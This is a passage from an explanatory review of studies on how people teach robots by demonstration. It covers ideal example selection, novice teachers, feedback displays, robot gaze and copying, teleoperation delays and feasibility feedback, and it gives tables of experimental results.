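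Brown and Niekum compared the programs on 20 random grids with eight features, using single actions as demonstrations. The older program chose between 5 and 8 actions on average, depending on how many candidates it drew, and the learner then acted wrongly in 19% to 31% of squares. SCOT chose 17, and the learner acted wrongly in fewer than 1%. SCOT took about a second, while the older program took between nine minutes and almost three hours.

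Both programs assume that the teacher knows the exact reward function and that the learner uses inverse reinforcement learning and perceives the same features as the teacher. If the robot's camera cannot tell mud from dark tile, the ideal demonstrations will teach it to avoid dark tile too. SCOT's guarantee also requires error-free demonstrations. A robot trained by behavioral cloning would learn little from the two muddy trips, because it does not infer w.

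A teacher who knows the exact reward function could type it in instead of giving examples. Zhu and colleagues answer that people often know a target without being able to state it in the learner's terms. For example, someone may recognize exactly the information they want from a web page but not know which model parameters would extract it. This is a good argument for teaching by example, but such a person can't run SCOT, which needs those parameters as input. So when people do the teaching, programs like SCOT are mainly useful as a standard of comparison and a source of advice.

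Brown and Niekum also built a learner that accounts for being taught by comparing the demonstrations it receives with the ones SCOT would have chosen to teach each candidate reward function. In one example, a teacher demonstrates a path along a row of colored squares. If black were the best color, a good teacher would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right. This teacher took a different path, so the learner assigns a lower probability to black being best. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than a standard one. But SCOT chose those demonstrations, so the result does not show how well the learner works when the teacher chooses badly.

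### What untrained people choose

Cakmak and Lopes also tested 80 people online, with ten in each of eight groups. Participants had to teach a robot to cross the terrain of a foreign planet. When they clicked on a square of the map, the program drew the best route from there, so they only chose where each demonstration began. The person who trained the best learner with the fewest examples would win four dollars. Everyone read that they should choose informative paths, and half also read that the most informative paths show every type of terrain and which way to go when several options are good.

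Of the 40 people who got this advice, 17 chose an ideal set of demonstrations, compared with 5 of the 40 who didn't get it. In the task most like the mud example, dark ground used ten times as much battery power as light ground. None of the ten people without advice found the ideal demonstration, and on average they failed to rule out 54% of the candidate reward functions. Four of the ten with advice found it, and their group's average was 30%. The ideal demonstration would have left less than 0.1%. Advice helped somewhat in all four tasks, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in this one. Some participants assumed that the longest path would teach the most. Others started right next to the goal, where there was almost nothing to decide, or stopped after too few demonstrations.

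Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, ran four experiments on simpler lessons, in which a program had to learn a category. In the first, 160 people taught it to recognize a type of cartoon face. In one version, the faces had 16 features with two possible values each, and a face was angry if the outer ends of its brows were raised and its mouth turned down. Four examples are enough to teach this. The teacher shows any angry face, then a second angry face with the other 14 features reversed, which proves that none of those 14 matters. Two more faces, one angry except for its brows and one angry except for its mouth, prove that both of these features matter. In general, if r of n features matter, the teaching dimension is r + 2, or n + 1 if that is smaller.

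The researchers highlighted the relevant features on the screen and the program labeled each face correctly, so the participants could only go wrong in their choice of faces. Even so, only 17 of the 80 people without instructions gave enough information to identify the category, and only one did it with the smallest possible number of examples. Of the 80 who got step-by-step instructions, 41 gave enough information, 17 of them with the minimum number of examples. After as many examples as an ideal teacher would have needed, the learner classified 39% of faces correctly if its teacher had no instructions and 82% if the teacher had them.

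People without instructions often changed one irrelevant feature at a time. This would make sense with a child, who might lose track if 14 things changed at once, but a program can easily compare all the features of two faces. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that these people may have been good teachers for some other learner. They also describe an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues on a threshold problem like the one with the plants. Most people began with the most extreme examples and worked inward, and nobody started at the boundary.

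The instructions were hard to follow. Several people could not remember which features they had already switched. Others made mistakes without noticing. Of the 80 people, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 followed the steps perfectly. So a company that gives its workers a teaching procedure cannot rely on them to report when they haven't followed it.

For many learners, nobody has an efficient method for finding the ideal examples. In three further experiments with 40 people each, Cakmak and Thomaz instead gave teachers a rule of thumb, which was to vary the examples and choose ones that are easy to confuse with the other category. This helped in all three, though with the faces it helped less than the step-by-step instructions. In one of the experiments, people used photographs to teach a program to tell polar bears from other animals. They knew that the program compared only colors.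 Teachers who had the rule sensibly chose other animals in the snow, but they also favored a picture of a panda. A panda looks similar to a polar bear to a person, but the colors in this picture were not similar at all. The teachers were still choosing partly by what looked similar to them.

People have the same difficulty with physical robots. In an earlier study, *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz found that people who taught a robot without instructions fell short of the ideal in several ways, and that they could teach much faster with the ideal strategy.

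### Showing teachers what the robot has learned

Instructions can cover what a typical learner needs, but a teacher can also choose better examples by seeing what their own learner still gets wrong. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, tested this with 30 people who had no background in robotics. The participants guided a small robot arm by hand through a flat maze, so that it would learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. Sena and Howard then tested the learned model from 140 starting points. They call the share of successes efficacy, and divide it by the number of demonstrations to get efficiency. A robot that succeeds from 90% of the starting points after six demonstrations has an efficiency of 15%.

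Without feedback, most people gave too few demonstrations, and only seven got reasonably good results. In another condition, after every demonstration, a screen showed the robot's path from each starting point, in green if it would succeed and in red if it would fail. With this display, everyone came close to maximum efficacy, and median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. When participants also had to follow rules about where to start the next demonstration, median efficiency was 14%, which was not significantly higher.

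A display like this is impractical for more complicated tasks, so in the second experiment the robot performed the task instead. Thirty-six workers at a horticultural business taught a robot to pick any of 100 plants from a tray and drop it into a bin. They had three sessions of up to 15 minutes each. Sena and Howard divided them into four groups of nine, which differed in what they saw during a session.

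| What teachers saw while teaching | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants the robot still could not handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating each demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Tests on plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Tests on five preset plants | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

The last two columns are totals for each group. The preset plants were the four in the corners of the tray and the one in the center, so teachers could see how well the robot applied the lesson to plants it had not seen. Only feedback from these preset tests improved efficiency significantly. Teachers who chose their own tests did little better than those who saw no feedback, which suggests that people find it hard to choose informative tests as well as informative examples. Replays had a different benefit, in that nobody who saw them demonstrated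 on the wrong plant, while each of the other groups made this mistake in three or four demonstrations.

Teaching became about 1.8 times as efficient in the first experiment and 1.7 times as efficient in the second, a gain of roughly 70% to 75%. Sena and Howard report these ratios as improvements of about 180% and 169%. In the second experiment, the teachers who saw the preset tests wasted the fewest demonstrations, but their robot was also left with the most plants it couldn't handle. They may have stopped too early, or they may have run out of time, since each round of five tests took about two minutes. The efficiency measure favors teachers who give a few excellent demonstrations and then stop, even if the robot still can't pick every plant, as a grower would need it to.

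### Recent tests and neural policies

Good teaching habits seem to carry over from one task to another. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), guidance improved novices' demonstrations of both the skills they had practiced and new tasks they had not trained for. The robots' results improved most on long tasks. It may therefore be worth teaching people to choose and give better demonstrations, even if a company cannot write instructions for every chore.

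It is harder to say what a good demonstration is for a neural network, because a teacher cannot work out by hand how one more example will change a large network. Zhu and colleagues write that a teacher who does not know the learner's algorithm can only supply examples and observe how good the result is. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) illustrates how misleading it can be to judge the demonstrations themselves, although it concerns what operators see on a display rather than which examples they choose. Novices controlled a robot hand remotely while looking at one of three renderings of it. Those who saw a version that emphasized only the thumb and index finger moved the most consistently on four of five measures and succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 320 for those who saw the hand's real shape.

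The researchers then used the demonstrations to train a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. They trained it with two representations of the scene as input. In a mug-placing task, the best-looking demonstrations led to the worst results of any novice group with one representation and the best with the other. As with the watering robot, how useful a demonstration is can depend on the learner.

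Even a teacher who understands the learner can lose track of what it has already learned. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studies teachers who show a robot pairs of arrangements and mark the better one. If the robot chooses the pair, it does so without knowing the answer, so the answer provides at most one bit of information on average, enough to halve the possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair that eliminates more than half. In simulations, teachers who always knew what the robot had learned needed about half as many rounds as a robot that chose its own pairs. Four teachers who took turns without seeing one another's lessons lost part of this advantage because they used rounds to teach things the robot had already learned.

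Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a second teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot learned more when it first told participants something it had learned that they were unlikely to know about, but the effect was small.

The people who film chores for Micro1 have a harder task than these participants. They do not see one another's videos, and the robot that will learn from the videos may not exist yet, so even an expert in machine teaching would have to guess which examples the robot will lack.

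## How the learner's reactions change the demonstration

Adults exaggerate and repeat their movements for babies as well as for children learning to tie their shoes. Brand and colleagues, who watched parents demonstrate unfamiliar objects, named this style motionese. They found that parents also come closer to a baby and simplify the movements. Masataka found a similar style in sign language. Deaf mothers sign more slowly to their deaf infants than to deaf friends, and they exaggerate and repeat the signs.

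Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning*, asked whether motionese could help a robot with no prior knowledge of a task. They filmed 15 parents stacking colored cups, first for their 8- to 11-month-old infants and then for their spouses. They ran the videos through a program that detects whatever stands out in color, brightness, edges, flicker or motion, without recognizing cups or hands.

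When parents were teaching their infants, the program picked out the cups more often just before the first move and just after the last one, though these differences were only statistical trends. Many parents held still at those moments, which made the bright cups stand out. Others tapped the first cup on the tray. During the task, parents stopped their hands to talk or smile shortly before or after one cup vanished into another, so the program picked out their faces significantly more often than when they were teaching an adult. A learner that notices the cups at the start and end can work out what changed, and the pauses divide the task into steps, but the learner would also have to work out that smiling is not part of the task.

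People seem to do something similar for robots. In earlier experiments, Nagai and Rohlfing's group used the same program to control where a simulated robot looked. People who taught this robot changed their movements as parents do with infants, perhaps because a learner that stares at whatever is bright or moving seems like an infant.

### A robot that copied without learning

Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, measured how a robot's reactions affect its teacher. They asked 59 adults with almost no experience of robots to teach a full-size humanoid eight everyday actions. Each participant sat across a table from the robot, moved an object, watched the robot's attempt, and could then repeat the demonstration as many times as they liked. The researchers excluded the data of one participant who ignored the instructions.

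For four of the actions, the path mattered. Someone showing how to clean a window with a sponge wants the learner to copy the wiping, wherever the sponge ends up. The other four depended on the end state, as when a phone's handset has to end up on the hook but can take any path there.

The robot copied half of the actions of each kind by reproducing the object's whole path. It copied the other half by moving the object straight to where the person had put it down, so a sponge used to wipe a window would not clean it. The researchers told participants that the robot would try to replicate their movements, but they had fixed in advance how it would copy each action. The robot responded to the person's movements without a hidden operator. It had no learning algorithm, however, so repeating a demonstration would not change how the robot copied it.

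People gave an average of 2.64 demonstrations when the robot copied only the end state and 1.56 when it copied the path. They gave the most, 2.99, when the path mattered and the robot ignored it. But they also demonstrated actions like hanging up the phone more often after end-state copying, about 2.3 times against 1.6, to judge from the published averages. The paper is inconsistent about whether this difference was significant. Vollmer and colleagues had counted end-state copying as correct for these actions, but the teachers apparently disagreed. The teachers may have cared about details of the movement that the researchers considered irrelevant. They may also have left out needless movements while teaching, so they saw nothing to correct when the robot copied the path faithfully.

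The robot's attempts also affected the content of the demonstrations. In an earlier analysis of the first action each person taught, the same group found that people emphasized the important parts the second time if the robot had got the action partly right, and simplified the action if the robot had got it wrong. The fourth recording of someone wiping a window may therefore differ from how they usually wipe windows, in ways that depend on what the robot did after the first three.

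The researchers also varied where the robot looked during the demonstration. With social gaze, it followed the object. If it was going to copy the action's end state, it looked ahead after two seconds to where the object should end up. It also looked at the person's face before and after its own attempt. With random gaze, it switched among five directions with timing modeled on toddlers watching their parents. With fixed gaze, it looked at a point between the person's face and the table. Each participant saw only one kind of gaze.

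| Robot's gaze | Mean speed of the demonstration | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.24 m/s | 8.98 s |
| Random | 0.28 m/s | 8.89 s |
| Fixed | 0.32 m/s | 6.74 s |

In the first demonstration of each action, before the robot had tried to copy it, people moved 25% more slowly and took a third longer with social gaze than with fixed gaze. Both differences were significant. Gaze had no significant effect on how much people paused or on how wide or rounded their movements were.

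Random gaze did not differ significantly from social gaze in its effect on speed or duration. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that a moving gaze is enough to make people feel they are communicating, even if it reflects no understanding. The durations support this, since they were almost identical with random and social gaze. The speeds are less clear, because the speed with random gaze was halfway between those in the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The random gaze was also random only in its order and timing. It was on the object, the object's starting point or its destination 88% of the time, so a teacher could reasonably have taken it for interest.

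The slowdown could mislead a robot that uses speed to infer what matters in a demonstration. People moved at 0.36 m/s when the path mattered and at 0.21 m/s when the end state did, so the robot might infer from slow movement that only the end state matters. But the robot's own gaze also changed people's speed, by about half as much as the type of action did. The robot would have to allow for the effect of its own head movements to interpret speed correctly.

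### Guessing what the learner has understood

Teachers cannot see what a learner is thinking, so they guess from its behavior and choose the next demonstration accordingly. With a child the guess is often right, because a child whose eyes follow a cup is usually thinking about the cup. With a robot it can be wrong, because an engineer can program the eyes separately from the learning. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, people slowed down their demonstrations for a robot that was not learning.

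The learner's reactions make it harder to treat the demonstrator as a fixed function. If people hang up a phone more slowly when a robot's head is turned toward their hands, the direction of the head is part of the situation, but most training recordings would leave it out. Behavioral cloning would then receive two speeds for what looks like the same situation. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer a false motive for the slower speed, such as a fear of breaking the phone.

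A robot needs to do little to make people believe that it is learning. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) showed 48 people online a simulated coach demonstrating boxing, rowing, swimming and frisbee to a simulated humanoid robot that could not learn. In one version, the robot stood still. In others, it looked at whichever of the coach's joints was moving least predictably, roughly copied the coach's movements one second later, or did both.

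On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the robot's ability to learn at 2.10 when it stood still, 4.13 when it looked, 4.88 when it copied and 5.63 when it did both. The robot copied after a one-second delay, which 30 people in a pilot had found more convincing than half a second or two seconds. At half a second, the robot may have seemed to be leading the coach.

The robot's behavior also changed what people thought of the coach. They rated the demonstrations' suitability at 3.35 when the robot stood still and 5.93 when it both looked and copied, although the coach's movements came from the same set of motion recordings throughout. A teacher who judges a demonstration by the learner's reactions could therefore be satisfied with a bad one. In their comments, participants said they would be more likely to adjust later demonstrations for a robot that did not copy. This fits Vollmer and colleagues'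 finding that people stopped sooner when the robot reproduced their path. But Sun and colleagues' participants only watched, so the study measured how people judge a robot learner, not how they would move in front of one.

### How closely teaching and learning are linked

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) proposes a scale for how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching. At the lowest level, no coupling, the robot does not learn from the interaction. For example, a coworker might correct how a warehouse robot positions a pallet, only for the robot to position the next one exactly as before. With singular coupling, the robot learns once, after the teacher has finished. With iterative coupling, it learns at several points during the session, such as after each hallway it has navigated. With step coupling, it learns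 continuously. DAgger is iterative because it retrains the policy after every round of corrections. The videos that Zeus films for Micro1 allow singular coupling at best.

Dallas and colleagues placed each study on the scale twice, once by when the robot's model changed and once by when the teacher could see signs of a change. The two placements can differ, since a robot may learn continuously while its teacher notices nothing until its behavior has changed a great deal. Conversely, Vollmer and colleagues' humanoid had no coupling, but its gaze made it seem to be learning continuously.

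In three of the studies without coupling, people exaggerated their actions or changed their timing for a robot that only seemed to respond. Dallas and colleagues call this an "illusion of perceived learning" and consider the extra work only a burden on the teacher, since it could not improve what the robot did later. That is true of the robot being taught, but if an engineer later trains another robot on the recordings, the exaggeration will affect that robot, for better or worse.

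Real coupling allows co-adaptation, in which demonstrator and learner each change in response to the other. The review suggests that this improves the data. When robots learned only after all the demonstrations had been given, teachers tended to give repetitive ones because they could not see what was missing. In one of the studies, a robot learned as it went along and asked for demonstrations of particular situations. It learned faster than a robot that received all its demonstrations in advance, and its teachers reported less mental effort. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of human input matters more than the amount.

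The review by Dallas and colleagues is small and preliminary. They selected 20 of the 195 references in one earlier article and say they did not intend a systematic survey. Conclusions about a single level of the scale often depend on three or four studies. Many of the comparisons also changed more than the timing. In one, the improved system asked people which of two movements they preferred, which gave it a new kind of data as well as closer coupling. In another, robots did better after training on earlier demonstrations, even though nothing changed for the teacher. Dallas and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of learning only once may be a lack of varied data, which closer coupling is only one way to fix.

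### Correcting a mistaken picture of the learner

If teachers adapt to an imagined learner, one remedy is to tell them when they are wrong about the learner. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried this with a virtual robot and a puzzle similar to sudoku. The robot had to fill a three-by-three grid with tokens so that no color, shape or size appeared twice in any row or column. It could place tokens but had not learned the concepts involved.

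People taught it by laying out three tokens at a time. If the tokens had three different colors, the robot learned that colors should differ. If all three were blue, it learned what blue is. In each round, the teacher also typed what they meant to teach, in at most ten words. The robot did not receive this text. A language model matched it to the list of concepts, and a separate program calculated a mismatch score:

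mismatch = 1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned)

The mismatch score is 1 if the robot learned nothing. Suppose someone wants to teach "large" but lays out three small tokens, thinking that the robot will notice what is missing. The robot learns "small" instead, so the score is also 1. Feedback based only on whether the robot had learned something would be positive here, and would encourage the teacher to continue with a method that doesn't work.

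However, the formula does not count concepts that the teacher intended to show but the robot failed to learn. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to show different shapes and colors but lays out two circles and a square, each a different color, and the robot learns only about color. The paper gives this a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 0, a perfect match. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5.

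Richter and colleagues divided 150 people into three groups of 50 and gave each person up to 25 rounds to teach a robot. People who got feedback based on the mismatch score taught it 81% of the concepts on average, compared with 73% for those told only whether the last round had taught the robot anything and 68% for those who got neither kind of feedback. The first group's advantage over the third was clear (p = 0.003). Its advantage over the second was barely significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and would not have been significant in a two-sided test.

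Richter and colleagues conclude that their feedback also helped teachers understand the robot, because the robots of teachers who received it learned faster as the session went on. But these teachers doubted that they understood it. When asked on a five-point scale whether they had a correct idea of how the robot learned, they averaged 2.06, slightly below the other two groups. Frustration was above 4 in every group. The feedback may have stopped people from pursuing bad methods without helping them see why those methods were bad. It was also hard to interpret, partly because it reflected the average mismatch over all rounds so far, so by round 20 a perfect lesson could improve it by at most 0.05.

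Huang and colleagues tried a more direct method, in which the learner shows its prediction of the teacher's next action. Their teachers sorted objects into three bins. Objects close to the bins belonged in the nearest one, and objects farther out belonged in the bin that matched their shape. Each time the teacher picked up an object, the learner predicted the bin from what it had learned so far and moved toward that bin.

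Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.8 to the rule that every object goes in the nearest bin and 0.2 to the rule that shape decides. It assumes that people follow their rule 90% of the time and otherwise choose one of the other two bins at random. The teacher picks up a round object that is nearest to bin 1 but belongs in bin 3. The learner gives bin 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.73, and moves toward it. The teacher now knows that the learner has not learned that shape matters. When the teacher puts the object in bin 3, the learner's probability for the shape rule rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or 0.82. If the teacher then picks up another such object, the learner will probably move to the correct bin.

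Huang and colleagues tested this online with 87 people and three kinds of learner. The first learner began with a strong preference for the nearest bin. Teachers who saw its predictions gave more examples of the shape rule, and it learned more. The second had no initial preference. Seeing its predictions did not improve the result, but gave teachers a more accurate idea of what it had learned. The third could not perceive shape at all. Teachers who saw its predictions kept demonstrating the shape rule until they realized it could not learn it, and it performed worse than when teachers saw no predictions. However, they finished with a better idea of what it couldn't do, while teachers who saw no predictions greatly overestimated it.

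The method worked less reliably on a physical robot, which turned its head toward the bin where it expected the object to go. Only nine of 17 students understood what the gaze meant. Others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or that it was nodding, because a glance at the low bin in front of it looked like a nod. Almost nobody noticed that the head turned more slowly when the robot was less certain. The nine who understood the gaze taught better with it. Everyone taught without the gaze first, so practice could have helped, but the other eight had just as much practice and did not improve. Teachers can misread a gaze even when it accurately reflects the robot's prediction, so a company that wants to use gaze this way should probably explain it to them first.

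### Robots that steer their teachers

A robot can also influence its teacher without correcting any of the teacher's beliefs. *Shaping Imbalance into Balance* (2023) addresses the problem that people demonstrate some situations far more often than others, which biases the learner toward the common ones. Engineers usually try to correct this after collecting the data. In this study, the robot instead guided the interaction so that the demonstrations came closer to a distribution chosen in advance. Policies trained on these demonstrations worked significantly better in new situations than policies trained on unguided ones.

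According to Dallas and colleagues, the robot did this by changing its position between demonstrations, while in the comparison condition it stayed where it was. People who taught the moving robot thought their demonstrations were more varied and considered variety more important. In both conditions, the robot learned only after the session. Its movements made it seem to learn during the session, and this time the data were also better. Other systems guide people openly. For example, *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (2023) describes a system that uses augmented reality to train novices to recognize informative demonstrations.

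When a robot steers a person's demonstrations, they become unrepresentative of what the person usually does. Suppose someone puts one plate in ten on the top shelf, and a robot steers them until half of their demonstrations use that shelf. The robot will handle the top shelf better, but a learner that treats the recordings as typical behavior will overestimate how often the person uses it by a factor of five. Engineers can correct this by giving each top-shelf demonstration less weight, if they know how often the person used the shelf before the robot intervened. To use imitation for alignment, they would need to record both that original frequency and the robot's cues.

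Vollmer and colleagues suggest that robots could deliberately copy actions incorrectly to learn what matters to the teacher. When their humanoid robot reproduced the whole path, people gave about one and a half demonstrations on average whether or not the path mattered, so the robot could not use the number of demonstrations to tell the two cases apart. When it copied only the end state, they gave 2.99 demonstrations if the path mattered and about 2.3 if it did not. A robot that is unsure whether the path matters could therefore ignore it once and see whether the person objects. This test would take more of the teacher's time and affect the next demonstration, since people simplified an action after the robot got it wrong.

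## How teleoperators change their movements for robots that will copy them

Vollmer and colleagues had participants move objects with their own hands while a robot faced them across a table. Many demonstrations now come from teleoperation, in which a person remotely controls the robot as it does the task. The recording contains only movements the robot can make, but people move very differently when they work through a machine.

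Praveena, Subramani and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations*, asked 24 people to stack foam and Lego blocks with a bare hand, with tongs fitted with sensors, by pushing a robot arm through the movements, and by controlling the same arm from a distance. The researchers measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a movement is unsteady.

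| Method | Time | Length of path | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand | 44 s | 284 cm | 0.03 m/s³ |
| Tongs | 73 s | 247 cm | 0.04 m/s³ |
| Pushing the robot's arm | 319 s | 561 cm | 0.25 m/s³ |
| Teleoperation | 715 s | 547 cm | 0.22 m/s³ |

Teleoperation took 16 times as long as working by hand. By comparison, the robot's gaze in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment slowed people by a quarter.

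These participants were novices, and operators improve greatly with practice. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a report by a team at the robot maker AgiBot, describes six operators who at first handled about 180 to 400 items per hour. Five to seven weeks later, they handled 790 to 1,030. Novices tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators move several at once. A robot trained on one person's early and late recordings can therefore learn two different ways of doing the same task.

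### Acting on what the robot cannot see

Suppose a robot's camera points at a kitchen counter, and a mug stands outside the picture, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. The operator, who is in the room and can see the mug, always correctly reaches for it with the robot's nearer arm. But the recordings show the same empty counter followed by the left arm in half of the cases and the right arm in the other half. However many recordings it trains on, behavioral cloning can do no better than give each arm a probability of one half, for an average penalty of −log(1/2), or 0.69, per choice.

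In an observation mismatch like this, a correct action seems arbitrary from the learner's data. Similarly, an inverse reinforcement learning program that assumes the operator saw only the counter will infer that the operator doesn't care which arm to use. People who write answers for a language model can cause the same mismatch by using knowledge that the model lacks.

The AgiBot team measured the effect with a block that started out of the robot's view. The robot had to pick up the block with the nearer hand and place it. Under the first protocol, operators stood in the room and could see the block. Under the second, they saw the scene from the robot's viewpoint but already knew where the block was. Under the third, they made the robot lean over and find the block before they chose an arm. The team fine-tuned π0.5, a model already trained on many other robot recordings, on each set of demonstrations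 and tested each resulting policy in 30 trials.

| What the operator did | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy picked up and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view but knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot look first | 100% | 60% |

The second protocol shows that sharing the robot's view is not enough, because operators can also act on what they remember. Under the third, the operator performs a search for the robot's benefit. This demonstrator adaptation is helpful because the recording then includes the reason for the choice. The policy must also keep the earlier images, or its choice will again be a guess once the robot straightens up and the block leaves the picture.

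The improvement in arm choice is far larger than chance would explain, but the increase in completed tasks, from 40% to 60%, is less certain because each policy had only 30 trials. Information about the block's location didn't guarantee success, since even the best policy failed to pick up and place the block in 12 trials.

For tasks like this, the AgiBot team recommends that operators see only what the robot's cameras show. Someone else must place the block, so that the operator doesn't know where it is and has to search for it. The operator then doesn't have to remember to add a search for the robot to copy. Operators can work from a screen for about an hour before they feel discomfort, compared with about 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset.

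If operators should see what the robot sees, simplifying both views in the same way might help. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* tested this by comparing three renderings of a robot hand. Eighteen novices and four experts made 2,200 attempts to put a simulated mug in a box. Two renderings replaced the hand with 11 points on its fingertips and joints. One colored all the points, and the other colored only the five on the thumb and index finger. The experts saw the hand's real shape.

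The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations at a time from each group. One kind of policy received the robot's joint positions and a dense point cloud from a depth camera. The other received only the 11 hand points and two points on the mug. The last two columns of the table give the share of trials in which each policy succeeded within 400 steps (20 seconds).

| What the operators saw | Successful demonstrations | Policy with the dense cloud | Policy with the hand points |
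|---|---|---|---|
| Real shape | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| All points in color | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger in color | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Real shape (experts) | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

The researchers conclude that engineers should choose the operator's display and the policy's input together, because the ranking of the novice groups changed with the policy. The advice is sensible, but a match between display and input does not explain the results. The group that saw all the points in color had the closest match but gained nothing from it, while the novices who saw the real hand and never saw the points gained almost nine percentage points.

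The thumb-and-finger display may have helped mainly because it was easier to use. Its operators rated the task's mental demand at 56 out of 100, compared with 81 for those who saw all the points in color. The colored points also brightened near the mug, a cue that people who saw the real hand did not get. Each group of novices had only six people, so one or two skilled operators could have changed the ranking.

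### Detours that the robot keeps

Operators also change their movements to cope with the equipment. If the video arrives late, an operator sees the gripper overshoot only after it has happened, then stops, waits for the picture to catch up and moves back. In a simulation by the AgiBot team, people took about 13 seconds to bring a robot's gripper to a target two centimeters wide. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds doubled this to 26 seconds, and a delay of 800 milliseconds raised it to 62.

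The controls can have a similar effect. When operators used the same hand controllers for the robot's arms, waist, head and wheels, they had to keep switching between them. They took a median of 35.7 seconds to pick something up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. This fell to 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and a headset controlled the head and wheels. Stiff arms also cause trouble when the robot touches something. If the operator slightly misjudges how a door swings, for example, the arm pushes against the hinge and the operator has to correct it repeatedly.

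These pauses and corrections help the operator complete the task, but the recording does not show why the operator made them. A robot trained on it may learn to pause where the operator was waiting for video, even though the robot does not need to wait for that video when it works alone.

The AgiBot team tested this with a task in which the robot's right arm moved a block and then its left arm did the same. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% had pauses and detours. In the demonstrations with pauses and detours, the wrist's path was 33% longer than in clean ones, and the jerk was about 1.8 times as high.

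The average demonstration was 0.215 meters longer in the 80% dataset than in the 0% dataset, and the policy's path was 0.194 meters longer, so the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. It reproduced only about 45% of the extra jerk, probably because small jolts in different directions partly cancel out when a network learns from many recordings. A detour takes the arm to places the clean demonstrations never reached, where the only recordings show how to continue the detour.

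The policy trained with 80% detours took 32.6 seconds to finish, 29% longer than the one trained on clean data. It also changed speed more often and reversed direction about three times as often. But long pauses did not increase steadily with the share of bad demonstrations. An engineer who checks only whether the robot succeeds and moves smoothly could miss most of these problems.

The experiment covered one task and one model, and the team does not explain where the demonstrations with detours came from. If operators took the detours on purpose, the detours may have been more regular than the ones delayed video causes, and so easier for a policy to learn.

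Removing long paths from the data can also remove useful behavior. When an operator makes the robot lean over to find a block, the path gets longer and the task takes more time, just as with a detour. Measuring distance alone doesn't distinguish a useful lean from a detour. The AgiBot team advises collectors to check the length, smoothness and duration of each demonstration but to keep movements that gather information.

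*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researchers at Siemens built to give operators feedback before they record the next demonstration. One program measures how long the robot stands still, how jerky its movements are, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how close the commands come to their limits. A second program compares camera images with an expert's demonstration to identify which step of the task the robot has reached. A language model then generates feedback for the operator on what went wrong, when it happened and what to change.

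The thresholds come from expert demonstrations of the same task, so the system could allow a pause that the experts also needed. In a pilot with three novices, the one who got this feedback improved faster than the other two. That novice might simply have been a quicker learner, so the pilot shows little beyond the fact that operators can use the system.

### Keeping hand-held demonstrations within the robot's limits

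People can avoid the delays of teleoperation by demonstrating with a hand-held gripper that records its own movements. The tool's shape makes them act more like a robot. When Praveena and colleagues' participants used tongs, they approached each block from a side that gave a good grip and turned it over by twisting the arm. With a bare hand, most of them flipped the block between their fingers, which a two-fingered gripper cannot do. Some people who had used the other methods first pinched the block between two surfaces even with bare hands.

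A tool does not stop people from moving faster than the robot can, or from reaching places that it can't. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, address this by predicting how well the robot could follow each movement. They first record the robot making many random movements, and from these recordings they train two models. One works out which command would produce a given movement, and the other predicts where the robot would end up after that command. The feasibility of a movement in one direction is

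feasibility = exp(−|predicted position − demonstrated position| / σ)

The number σ sets how strict the feasibility score is. Suppose σ is one centimeter, and the person moves the handle five centimeters in the time the robot could move only three. The two-centimeter gap gives a score of e⁻², or about 0.14. If the robot could follow exactly, the score would be 1. The program averages six such scores, three for the gripper's position and three for its angle.

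Fifteen people used the device to move a peg from one vial to another around an obstacle and to trace a circle five times. Everyone first worked without feedback. Then five people felt the handle vibrate when a movement was not feasible, five saw a color-coded picture of their movement afterward, and five got both. The researchers trained a policy on each person's demonstrations and measured how often the robot succeeded.

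| Feedback to the demonstrator | Peg task | Circle task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Picture | 78% | 60% |
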